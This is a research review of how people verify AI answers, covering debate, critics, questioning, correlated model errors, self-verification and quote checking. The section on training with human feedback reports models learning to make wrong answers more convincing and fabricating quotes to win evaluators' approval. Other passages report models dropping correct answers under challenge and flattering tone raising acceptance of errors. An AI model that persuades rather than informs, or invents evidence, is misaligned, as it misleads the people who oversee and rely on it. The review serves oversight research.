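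Two-sided explanations led to the lowest false trust but tied with reasoning traces on accuracy. Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, while traces and one-sided explanations just persuade people to accept answers.

The reported figures don't support such a strong conclusion. False trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, and only one point lower with two-sided explanations than with traces. With summaries, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged, which is what an informative aid should do.

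The study was also small, with about 100 judgments behind each acceptance rate, and the results section includes no significance tests. People accepted wrong answers 7 percentage points less often with two-sided explanations than with no explanation, but this difference is about equal to its standard error. The clearest differences are for right answers, which people accepted more often with traces and with one-sided arguments. Each of these increases is about twice its standard error. These standard errors treat the judgments as independent, although each person made eight of them and half of the problems were the same for everyone.

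Two-sided explanations were not clearly better for the people who most needed help. Among participants who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 58.9% with traces and 56.7% with two-sided explanations, and false trust was slightly lower with traces. Two-sided explanations did best among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. Perhaps these readers knew enough to tell valid objections from baseless ones, but the subgroups are too small to be sure.

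In one problem from the paper, DeepSeek R1 had correctly solved an integral. The case against its answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as treating an even function as odd, but did not show that the solution contained any of them. A reader who notices this learns that the objector found nothing wrong, but a less careful reader may take the list as a reason to doubt the answer.

Traces may give readers a different kind of warning, since a confusing trace may be a sign of a wrong answer. People found only 56.5% of the traces helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, compared with 83.0% of the one-sided arguments. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. Their judgments on answers with unhelpful traces were right 66.7% of the time, partly because most of those answers were wrong. In the published example,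 the trace includes repeated checks on whether a rule applies, and the summary leaves these doubts out. If a summary also removes signs of real confusion, it could make a wrong answer look more reliable.

The tie on accuracy also depends on the researchers' choice to make half of the answers wrong. If the model were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, they would be 72% accurate with traces and 66% accurate with two-sided explanations. False trust would be about 7% with either, because there would be few wrong answers to accept.

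A knowledgeable reader can check an objection to an exam answer from the text of the question alone, as with the LSAT questions, but usually needs a source to check an objection to a factual claim.

### Lower accuracy when the model is right

Two-sided arguments repeatedly made people less likely to accept both the model's errors and its correct verdicts. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people shown two-sided explanations were 11 points more accurate when the model was wrong than people shown one-sided arguments, but 6 points less accurate when it was right. Contrastive explanations had the same effects in the GPT-3.5 experiment. In the COVID-19 experiment, accuracy after a debate was 33 points higher than with a wrong consultant and 14 points lower than with a right one.

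The tie-point formula gives the model accuracy below which two-sided arguments are better overall. This threshold is about 64% based on the study by Palod and colleagues, 70% based on the COVID-19 experiment, and 60% based on the GPT-3.5 experiment. These estimates are rough and come from different tasks, but all three suggest that two-sided arguments suit claims on which the model is unreliable. A system could show them only for claims with low confidence scores, although the one-turn debate at DeepMind did not help on such claims.

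Presenting arguments for both sides has a drawback because one side must argue against the correct answer, and an assigned opponent will produce objections even when there is nothing to object to. When the model is usually right, any display that withholds its verdict also deprives people of useful information, including a display that shows only the model's two most likely answers.

Elasky and colleagues tested a format that avoids forced objections. One model solves a problem, and a second copy of that model acts as a critic that can agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. They tested five combinations of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and compared the results with those from consultancy.

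In three combinations, the critic reduced the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points, while its rate of rejecting right ones stayed about the same. Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided almost all of the benefit.

In the other two combinations, the critic did not help. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solutions much less often once a critic had commented. The judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five combinations are too few to support a general rule, and all the judges were models. If people respond the same way, a critic that is free to agree could preserve their accuracy on right answers, but a critic that agrees with a wrong answer would give them another reason to accept it.

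## Questioning the model instead of reading a fixed explanation

In a conversation, the person chooses which weakness to examine instead of depending on an opposing model to find it. They can ask for a source, go back over a doubtful step, or rephrase the question to see whether the answer changes. A fixed explanation is the same for every reader, so it may not cover the point a particular reader doubts. But the replies in a conversation come from the model that may have made the original mistake, and each further reply could persuade the person to accept it.

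### A question that exposes an error

Suppose a verifier has to judge the claim that the Eiffel Tower was the world's tallest structure until the Empire State Building opened in 1931. The model calls the claim true and explains that the tower reached 300 metres in 1889 and the Empire State Building reached 381 metres. Both heights are correct, and the explanation is internally consistent.

The verifier asks whether the Empire State Building was taller than the Eiffel Tower, and the model confirms it. This answer doesn't help, because it would be the same if the claim were false. The verifier then asks which structures over 300 metres existed before 1931. The model names the Chrysler Building, completed in 1930 at 319 metres. The claim is therefore false, because the Eiffel Tower had lost its title as the tallest structure before the Empire State Building opened.

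Asking about other tall structures worked because it could turn up a fact that refuted the claim, without hinting at the answer the verifier expected. It also depended on the model being able to name the Chrysler Building. If the model had given no counterexample, the verifier might have wrongly taken that as confirmation. The verifier should still check the date in a source, since models can also make up counterexamples.

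Simply asking "Are you sure?" is less useful, because a model may give up right answers as well as wrong ones. Let *p* be the chance that the first verdict is right, *a* the share of right verdicts that the model abandons when challenged, and *b* the share of wrong verdicts that it abandons. If the model changes its answer, then

chance that the first verdict was wrong = (1 − p)·b / [(1 − p)·b + p·a]

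Suppose the model is right on 80% of claims, and it abandons 60% of its wrong verdicts and 30% of its right ones. Only a third of the verdicts it abandons are wrong, so the verifier would usually do better to keep them. If a neutral question leads the model to contradict 50% of its wrong verdicts but only 5% of its right ones, 71% of the contradicted verdicts are wrong.

### Early experiments with unreliable models

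Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could get reliable answers by chatting with an unreliable model (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*). Their study at Anthropic used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is better at a task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts work with the model, and the researchers use expert answers only to check the results.

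One set of multiple-choice questions came from practice exams in many subjects (the MMLU benchmark). The other came from QuALITY, a collection of long texts also used in early debate experiments, and people had five minutes per question. Each set had five participants, but the researchers excluded one from each group for being more accurate alone than the model. The other four in each group answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

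| | Exam questions | Questions on long texts |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People chatting with the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone, which is complementarity. They must also have corrected many of the model's errors. Even if they were right on every exam question that the model answers correctly by itself, their accuracy on the rest was at least

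w = (0.754 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) ≈ 0.43

The minimum is also about 43% for the long texts, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. These figures are rough because the model's score comes from a larger set of questions.

Before asking the model to answer an exam question, some participants asked it for definitions and individual facts, which one person said kept them from being "primed into believing false answers". They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and cleared the model's memory of the conversation before asking the next one. For the long texts, they asked for a quote and searched the text to confirm it.

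Clearing the conversation helped because the model tended not to contradict its earlier answers. But it readily changed them when participants corrected it, even when the participants had misunderstood something. So a model may repeat an answer only because it gave that answer before, or withdraw it only because the person disagreed.

Participants also asked questions that took a fact for granted, such as why a character was not at a party, instead of asking whether he was there. They found this useful for facts they had already confirmed. If the assumed fact is false, though, such a question can lead the model to make up a reason.

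Good tactics can still fail when the model repeats the same mistake. One exam question asked which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and colleagues. The right answer was authoritarian leadership. A participant asked the model whether the answer was laissez-faire leadership and, in a separate conversation, whether it was authoritarian leadership. The model said no both times. The participant chose democratic leadership, which the model had called the most productive. A clue to the error was that the model had ranked authoritarian leadership in the middle in one conversation and last in another.

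Chatting with the model raised people's average confidence on exam questions from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy. When the four participants' combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

Bowman and colleagues showed participants the right answer after each question, so participants could learn which tactics worked. A verifier with a new claim gets no such feedback. Nobody in the study read a fixed explanation, so the gain can't be credited to questioning specifically.

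In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues studied a simpler form of questioning with 342 crowdworkers. Each person answered half of a ten-question quiz alone and half with one of four early models. They could send as many queries as they liked, but the model received only the latest one, so it could not follow a conversation.

People were right 69% of the time with an early version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and 48% of the time with the original GPT-3. They sent an average of 1.78 queries per question to the first model and 2.66 to the original. People evidently asked more when the replies were less useful, so a high number of queries doesn't mean the checking succeeded. Over time, people phrased fewer of their queries as questions and included the answer options more often.

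A model's accuracy when answering alone did not always predict how much it helped people. On nutrition, the model that scored lowest alone tied for the best results as an assistant. On US foreign policy, two models scored higher alone than the people who used them. The quiz pool had only six questions per subject, so these results may not hold for other questions.

### More persuasion, for better or worse

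Conversation can make a model more convincing whether or not it is right. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which UK adults either discussed a political issue with an AI or read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. The reported differences imply that the messages shifted attitudes by about 7 percentage points and the conversations by about 10. For GPT-4o, roughly 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

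The conversations averaged nine minutes, while 200 words take about a minute to read, so much of the extra effect may come from the amount of argument rather than the exchange itself. Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI persuaded people more effectively than skilled human persuaders, largely by supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

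These experiments measured political attitudes and donations, not accuracy about facts. Being able to ask questions doesn't reliably protect people from a persuasive model that is wrong. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges could question the consultant, but a consultant arguing for a wrong answer still persuaded about half of them to abandon a correct one.

Presenting information as a conversation can be enough to make false information more believable. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants received the same information as an encyclopedia page, as a chatbot reply that appeared as if being typed, or as speech from a voice assistant. On half of the topics, the information contained errors or contradictions.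 In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate from inaccurate information with the voice assistant than with the page. With the chatbot, they were significantly worse only in the second experiment.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people screenshots of two true and two false health texts. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the credibility of the false texts at an average of 2.17 when they looked like an article and 2.56 when they looked like a conversation with ChatGPT. The format did not significantly affect ratings of the true texts. The false texts scored even higher as forum posts (2.83), so the effect isn't specific to AI. It may also depend on the topics, because the study used only two false texts, one on urine therapy and one on high blood pressure.

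Participants in these two studies could not ask questions, so the results show a possible drawback of the conversational format but not any benefit that questioning might bring.

### The missing comparison with a fixed explanation

No experiment from 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people either to question a model about factual claims or to read its fixed explanation of the same claims. Such an experiment would also need a third group that reads a longer fixed text, to separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of receiving more information.

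The closest experiment is by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with a ready-made chatbot answer, and half the answers were wrong. For example, when the question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the wrong answer was a mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress. People could send the chatbot follow-up messages, search the web or consult another AI system.

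Across all questions, whether the chatbot's first answer was right or wrong, people who sent more messages were significantly more accurate (p = .006). When the first answer was wrong, the association was positive but not significant (p = .11). The data are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of a right answer to odds about 60% higher for each standard deviation of additional messages. The number of messages was almost unrelated to how often people accepted the wrong answer (p = .93).

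These are only correlations, because people chose whether to ask the chatbot anything. Those who trusted chatbots more were more likely to message this one and less likely to consult other sources.

People also agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers significantly more often when it began its answers with "Amazing question!" and used emojis than when its tone was neutral, although their accuracy was not significantly lower. A friendly tone could therefore offset some of the benefit of being able to ask questions.

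### Clicking through an explanation

A different kind of interaction lets people step through a fixed explanation. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats and said whether each was right and, if not, where it went wrong. Nine of the ten solutions contained an error.

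| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Located the wrong step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | about 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The graph has a node for each quantity and links for the operations between them. For a problem about the area of a tiled floor, a student could follow the tile size through to the room's width, length and area. People were significantly more accurate with all three interactive formats than with plain text, but they weren't significantly faster with any of them.

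Nine of the ten solutions each student checked were wrong, so a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did. With only one correct solution per student, the study also provides little evidence about how often students reject correct solutions. Locating the error is a better measure because students can't do it by rejecting everything. The paper reports the same overall statistical test result for accuracy, error location and time, so at least two of the three are probably misprints. Its separate comparisons between formats still favour the interactive ones.

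The experiment tested errors in reasoning. Clicking through an explanation also differs from asking questions, because it shows only what the explanation already contains. A graph of the Eiffel Tower explanation would connect two correct heights to a false conclusion, but it would not include the Chrysler Building, which the explanation never mentioned.

### Judgment after the AI is gone

Questioning a model could also teach people to judge later claims without it. *Beyond AI* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 31 people aged 22 to 36. Participants rated nine real social media posts about climate change, each pairing a scientific map with a misleading headline. They judged three posts alone, then three with AI help, then three alone again. For the AI help, a sidebar showed fixed ratings and explanations from ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a button opened a chatbot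 for further questions.

On a scale from −5 (not credible) to +5 (completely credible), the average rating fell from −1.20 to −2.29 with AI help. After the help ended, it was −1.98, still significantly lower than at the start. People also referred to evidence and sources more often in their written reasons than they had at the start.

Every headline was misleading, so lower ratings could reflect better judgment or more suspicion of everything. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the increased scepticism as better calibration. The study also had no group that rated all nine posts without AI, so practice or differences between the posts could explain some of the change. Because people had the sidebar and the chatbot together, the results can't show what questioning added to the fixed advice. The session took about an hour, too short to show a lasting effect.

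A longer study found no sign that people had learned to detect false news. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people over four weeks. At weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether news headlines and images were real or fabricated, discussed them with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to persuade participants of the right answer.

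Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points during the conversations, but the gain did not carry over to new items. After the conversations, accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with almost all of the decline on fabricated news. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any AI help, was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but this difference could be due to chance (p = .127).

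The evidence that people gained no lasting skill is stronger than the evidence that the AI made them worse. No group did the same tasks without AI, so boredom or tiredness could explain the decline. The larger drop came at the end of sessions, after people had spent time talking to the AI, and accuracy partly recovered by the start of the next session.

Rani and colleagues also removed the six of 55 news items that their AI misjudged. People who deferred to the AI were therefore nearly always right, and the 21-point gain doesn't show how they would have responded to its errors. In an exploratory analysis, people were better at detecting new fabrications after conversations in which the AI asked guiding questions (r = 0.29). Such questions may help people practise their own judgment, but a correlation can't establish that.

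Participants' impressions did not reliably reflect what they had learned. The researchers classified 18 of the 67 as having moved from scepticism to confidence in the AI's help. One of them complained in week 0 that the AI had cited no sources, but wrote in week 4 that it had taught them to cross-check information. Yet the group as a whole had become no better at judging news without the AI.

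## Aids from the model being checked and aids from other sources

A person who questions a model about its verdict, or reads its explanation, relies on the same system that may have made the mistake. If the model misread a passage when it judged the claim, it may well misread it again when it explains the verdict. A second model could catch the error, but it may have been trained on much of the same text and make the same error. A retrieved passage has an outside author, so its errors usually have a different cause. But a model may have chosen the passage, or the model being checked may have learned a false statement from the same page.

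An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and two checkers each endorse 95% of the right ones. The first checker also endorses one in five of the wrong answers (4% of all answers), while the second endorses nine in ten (18% of all answers). Then 5% of the answers the first checker endorses are wrong, compared with 19% for the second. A reader therefore learns almost nothing from the second checker's approval, since 20% of the answers were wrong to begin with.

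### Models that check their own answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged its own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

To test whether this simply meant that the models accept almost anything, the researchers had every model judge wrong answers from all six models, without revealing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how easily each model's errors passed, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was the checker's own. At those ratios, a checker that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

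Even when the models answered the question again without seeing the first answer, they repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. In a narrower check, which worked better, the researchers used a disagreement between the first answer and a new one to identify a single visible difference. The model then looked for that difference without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the models had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

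No people took part, and the figures may not carry over to factual claims or stronger models. But the comparison shows that an error's origin can matter even when the checker has no information about where the error came from.

### Mistakes that different models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

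Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, regardless of who made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A person who checks one model's answer against a model from another company may therefore get the same mistake again.

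However, random choice is a low baseline, because one wrong option may be more plausible than the others, and two accurate models will appear to share an error whenever the answer key is wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models make the same mistake on true-or-false claims. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be their error rates and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. Then

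share on which both are wrong = e₁·e₂ + ρ·√[e₁(1 − e₁)·e₂(1 − e₂)]

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. The table shows the formula's results for a model that is wrong on 20% of claims.

| Checker's error rate | Correlation of errors | Claims on which both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
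| 20% | 0.875 | 18.0% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

The correlations in this example are averages from Gorbett and colleagues, who found 0.36 for pairs of open-weight models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Switching to a checker from another family lowers the overlap here by less than two points, while halving the checker's error rate lowers it by more than three.

The researchers' own data also showed little benefit from mixing model families. Pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. A second measurement method gave 8.4% and 8.9%, respectively. Both methods used the models' internal activity to determine their judgments, so the results might differ for written answers.

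The researchers report that when a typical pair of models agreed in their written answers that a claim was true, they were wrong between 8% and 37% of the time on three datasets, and less than 3% of the time on a set of simple statements. Half of the claims in these tests were false, so the risk would be lower with a model that is usually right.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The method gives each model two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The test can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

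Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. This is close to judging whether a passage supports a claim. For *n* models whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

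effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could raise that to only about 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time.

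Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and the sample included many sentences on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings. But *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, reports a similar figure, with 21 judges worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. The panel still outperformed each individual judge.

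A second model can also help because it is better at the task, which is easy to mistake for a benefit of independence. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviews of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. This was not significantly more than two reviews by the other model found, so the other model may just have been the better reviewer. Because the errors were planted, the experiment can't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

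### Critiques that help people find errors

A model can still help people find flaws in its own work, particularly if its developers train it to look for them. In an early experiment at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model both to summarize some aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In their example, the model described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was the video game Minecraft.

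Paid raters then looked for flaws in summaries, alone or with eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws. In summaries written by the same model, raters found at least one flaw 78% of the time with critiques and 54% without them. Their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale.

Raters who see many critiques may accept some bad ones, so the researchers also used summaries in which a person had hidden a flaw. Raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the flaws reported with critiques to be valid, compared with 73% of those reported without them. The extra flaws were therefore mostly real. However, this check covered only flaws introduced by people, so it doesn't show that the model was equally good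 at exposing its own errors.

The model also seemed to recognize flawed answers that it could not criticize usefully. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap shrank in larger models. If a model can't put a problem into words, people need another signal, such as a low confidence score.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. Their critic, CriticGPT, started from the same partly trained model as the versions of ChatGPT in the study. Its training had four main steps:

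1. Contractors added subtle bugs to code by ChatGPT and described each bug.
2. The critic wrote several critiques of the altered code.
3. Contractors rated the critiques, with the description of the bug available to them.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to produce critiques that would receive high ratings.

Contractors who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those by human reviewers in 63% of cases on code with errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each task. A person had already caught all of the ChatGPT errors in this test, so it left out the errors that people are most likely to miss.

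The critic also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques found about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false complaints, though still more than people working alone. Jain and colleagues note that these teams did not exceed the AI's own performance, which is true of the number of bugs found but not of false complaints.

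Invented flaws matter most when answers are usually right. Suppose 20% of answers contain a serious flaw, and a critic finds 70% of these but also invents a flaw in 30% of the sound answers. It then correctly flags 14% of all answers and wrongly flags 24%, so most of its warnings are false. McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of critiques of faulty code, but not how often a critique persuades someone to reject sound code.

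In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated as flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave such answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. This suggests that the first ratings had missed many errors, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the critiques helped, because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged and persuasive critiques could have lowered some ratings unfairly.

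Later work has found limits to this kind of help. Elasky and colleagues had mixed results with critics, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that missing steps were the hardest flaws in a chain of reasoning for both people and models to detect. Unlike a contradiction or an invented fact, a missing step does not appear in the text, so a checker has to know what should have been there. Adding a model to a human check may therefore do little to catch missing steps.

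### Explanations trained to win approval

The origin of an explanation also includes the training that shaped it. If developers reward a model when people approve its answers, and people see the model's explanation before they decide, then training can improve the answers or make the explanations more persuasive. In the notation of the accuracy formula, where *p* is the model's accuracy and *r* and *w* are people's accuracy on its right and wrong answers,

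share of answers approved = p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − w)

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and people approve 90% of its right answers and catch half of its wrong ones. They then approve 82% of its answers. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% would raise approval to 86%. Approval would also rise to 86% if the error rate stayed at 20% but the errors became more convincing, so that people caught only 30% of them. A reward based only on approval doesn't distinguish between these two changes.

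Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. The first model's reward came from a separate model trained to predict human judgments. They tried two versions of this reward model, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences among chatbot replies. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, which stood in for the few simple checks people usually make.

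Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training. The 35 people who judged story answers could see the story but had only three minutes for each answer. Ten students judged the programs. They could run each program and had ten minutes to judge it.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
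| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The comparison used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. Before training, it sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Training that removes such contradictions takes away a warning sign that readers can spot without consulting a source.

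A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and reran one of its three experiments. The model that gave the rewards never saw the stories, so it could not check whether an answer was right. The software also cut the stories so short that the model being trained lacked the information needed to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. In the rerun, that model learned to answer almost every question with the same letter, either A or B.

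When Chandna and colleagues provided the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the same model but shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. The original experiment is therefore good evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its reward has access to the facts, but weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback has the same effect.

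The rerun did not include human evaluators, so it does not show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Answers can become both more accurate and more persuasive, in which case people would see fewer errors but catch a smaller share of them.

The difference between the two runs suggests that when developers use aided judgments as a reward, whatever gives the reward needs access to the evidence. Raters could check the model's explanation against passages that the model did not write. Developers can also reward explanations on claims with known answers. Wen and colleagues found that models rewarded for correctness misled people far less when the models were wrong.

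Selecting which explanation to show can have a similar effect without further training. The DeepMind assistant shows the explanation that people will probably prefer, which favours convincing explanations whether or not they are sound.

### Quotes that a program has checked

Verbatim quotes fall between a model's explanation and an independently chosen passage, because a person wrote the words but a model selected them. The model supplies a quote and identifies its source. Software can then search the source for those exact words, without using a language model, and reject the quote if they are missing.

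A program can search the stored copy of a source to confirm that a quote appears there, which rules out invented sentences and altered figures. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics that it presented as quotes, and an evaluator agreed with the answer because of them. Such a program would have rejected these quotes.

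The same model also picked genuine fragments that seemed to support wrong answers, and a program would have accepted those. Such fragments are easier to find in long documents because there are more sentences to choose from. Suppose one sentence in 200 would appear to support a particular false claim when read alone. If such sentences occur independently, a document of 500 sentences contains at least one 92% of the time. A model searching for support would usually find one, whereas three sentences drawn at random would include one only 1.5% of the time.

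Even an exact quote can mislead if it leaves out context. For example, an article might say, "Early reports suggested that the drug halved infections. A larger trial found no effect." Quoting only "the drug halved infections" leaves out that the claim came from early reports. Requiring complete sentences would fix that, but the quote could still omit the larger trial, which contradicted those reports. Showing the full paragraph would solve the problem here, but not if the correction appeared several pages later.

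An exact match between a quote and its source does not show that the source is right. A program can confirm a quote from a company's advertisement as easily as one from a scientific study. Even an accurate, fair and reliable quote may be about something other than the claim.

Developers can reduce selection problems by having a model look for evidence on both sides, as the DeepMind assistant did. They can also use a separate search that doesn't include the model's answer and show its top results whichever verdict they support.

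### Separating real origin from stated origin

Readers may be influenced by who they think produced an aid, regardless of its content. Irons and colleagues told everyone who saw explanations that a different AI had written them, so the experiment can't show whether this description increased people's trust. Jin and colleagues varied who had actually made the error, but they used models rather than people as checkers.

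To measure how an explanation's stated origin affects readers, researchers would need to keep the explanation identical and vary only its label. One group could read that the answering model wrote it, another that a different model did, and a third that a human expert did. Any difference between the groups in how often people accepted wrong answers would come from the label. A group with no label would show whether people already assume that an explanation comes from the model that gave the answer.

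To test whether an aid's actual source matters, an experiment would keep the label the same and vary where the text came from. It would use errors that one model made on its own, because planted errors leave out the shared mistakes that make the source important. People would see that model's own explanation, a second model's assessment, or a passage found by a search that didn't use the answer. The second model should be about as accurate as the first, or the experiment would mainly measure the benefit of a better checker. The texts should also be similar in length.

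Such experiments would need about 385 independent judgments of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of those answers from 50% to 40%, and more if each person judged several. They would also need to include right answers, to show whether an apparently independent check helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them more willing to agree.

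## When the model is more accurate than the person

A model that searches the web before judging a claim is often more accurate than a crowdworker, even one who can read what the model found. When it is, having a person decide every claim gives worse results than accepting the model's verdicts. People can still raise accuracy by deciding only the claims on which they do better than the model, but someone first has to identify those claims.

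Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. To compare tasks scored on different scales, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

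People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). One team ran the same experiment on several tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

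In *AutoAnalysis*, an update on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to select 420 papers and extract the results, then checked small samples themselves. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those studies may have differed in other ways too.

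### Routing claims by confidence

One way to divide the work is to let the model's confidence decide who judges each claim:

1. The model judges every claim and gives each verdict a confidence score.
2. The developer chooses a threshold.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the model's verdict stands.
4. People judge the remaining claims without being bound by the model's verdict. If several people judge a claim, the majority decides.

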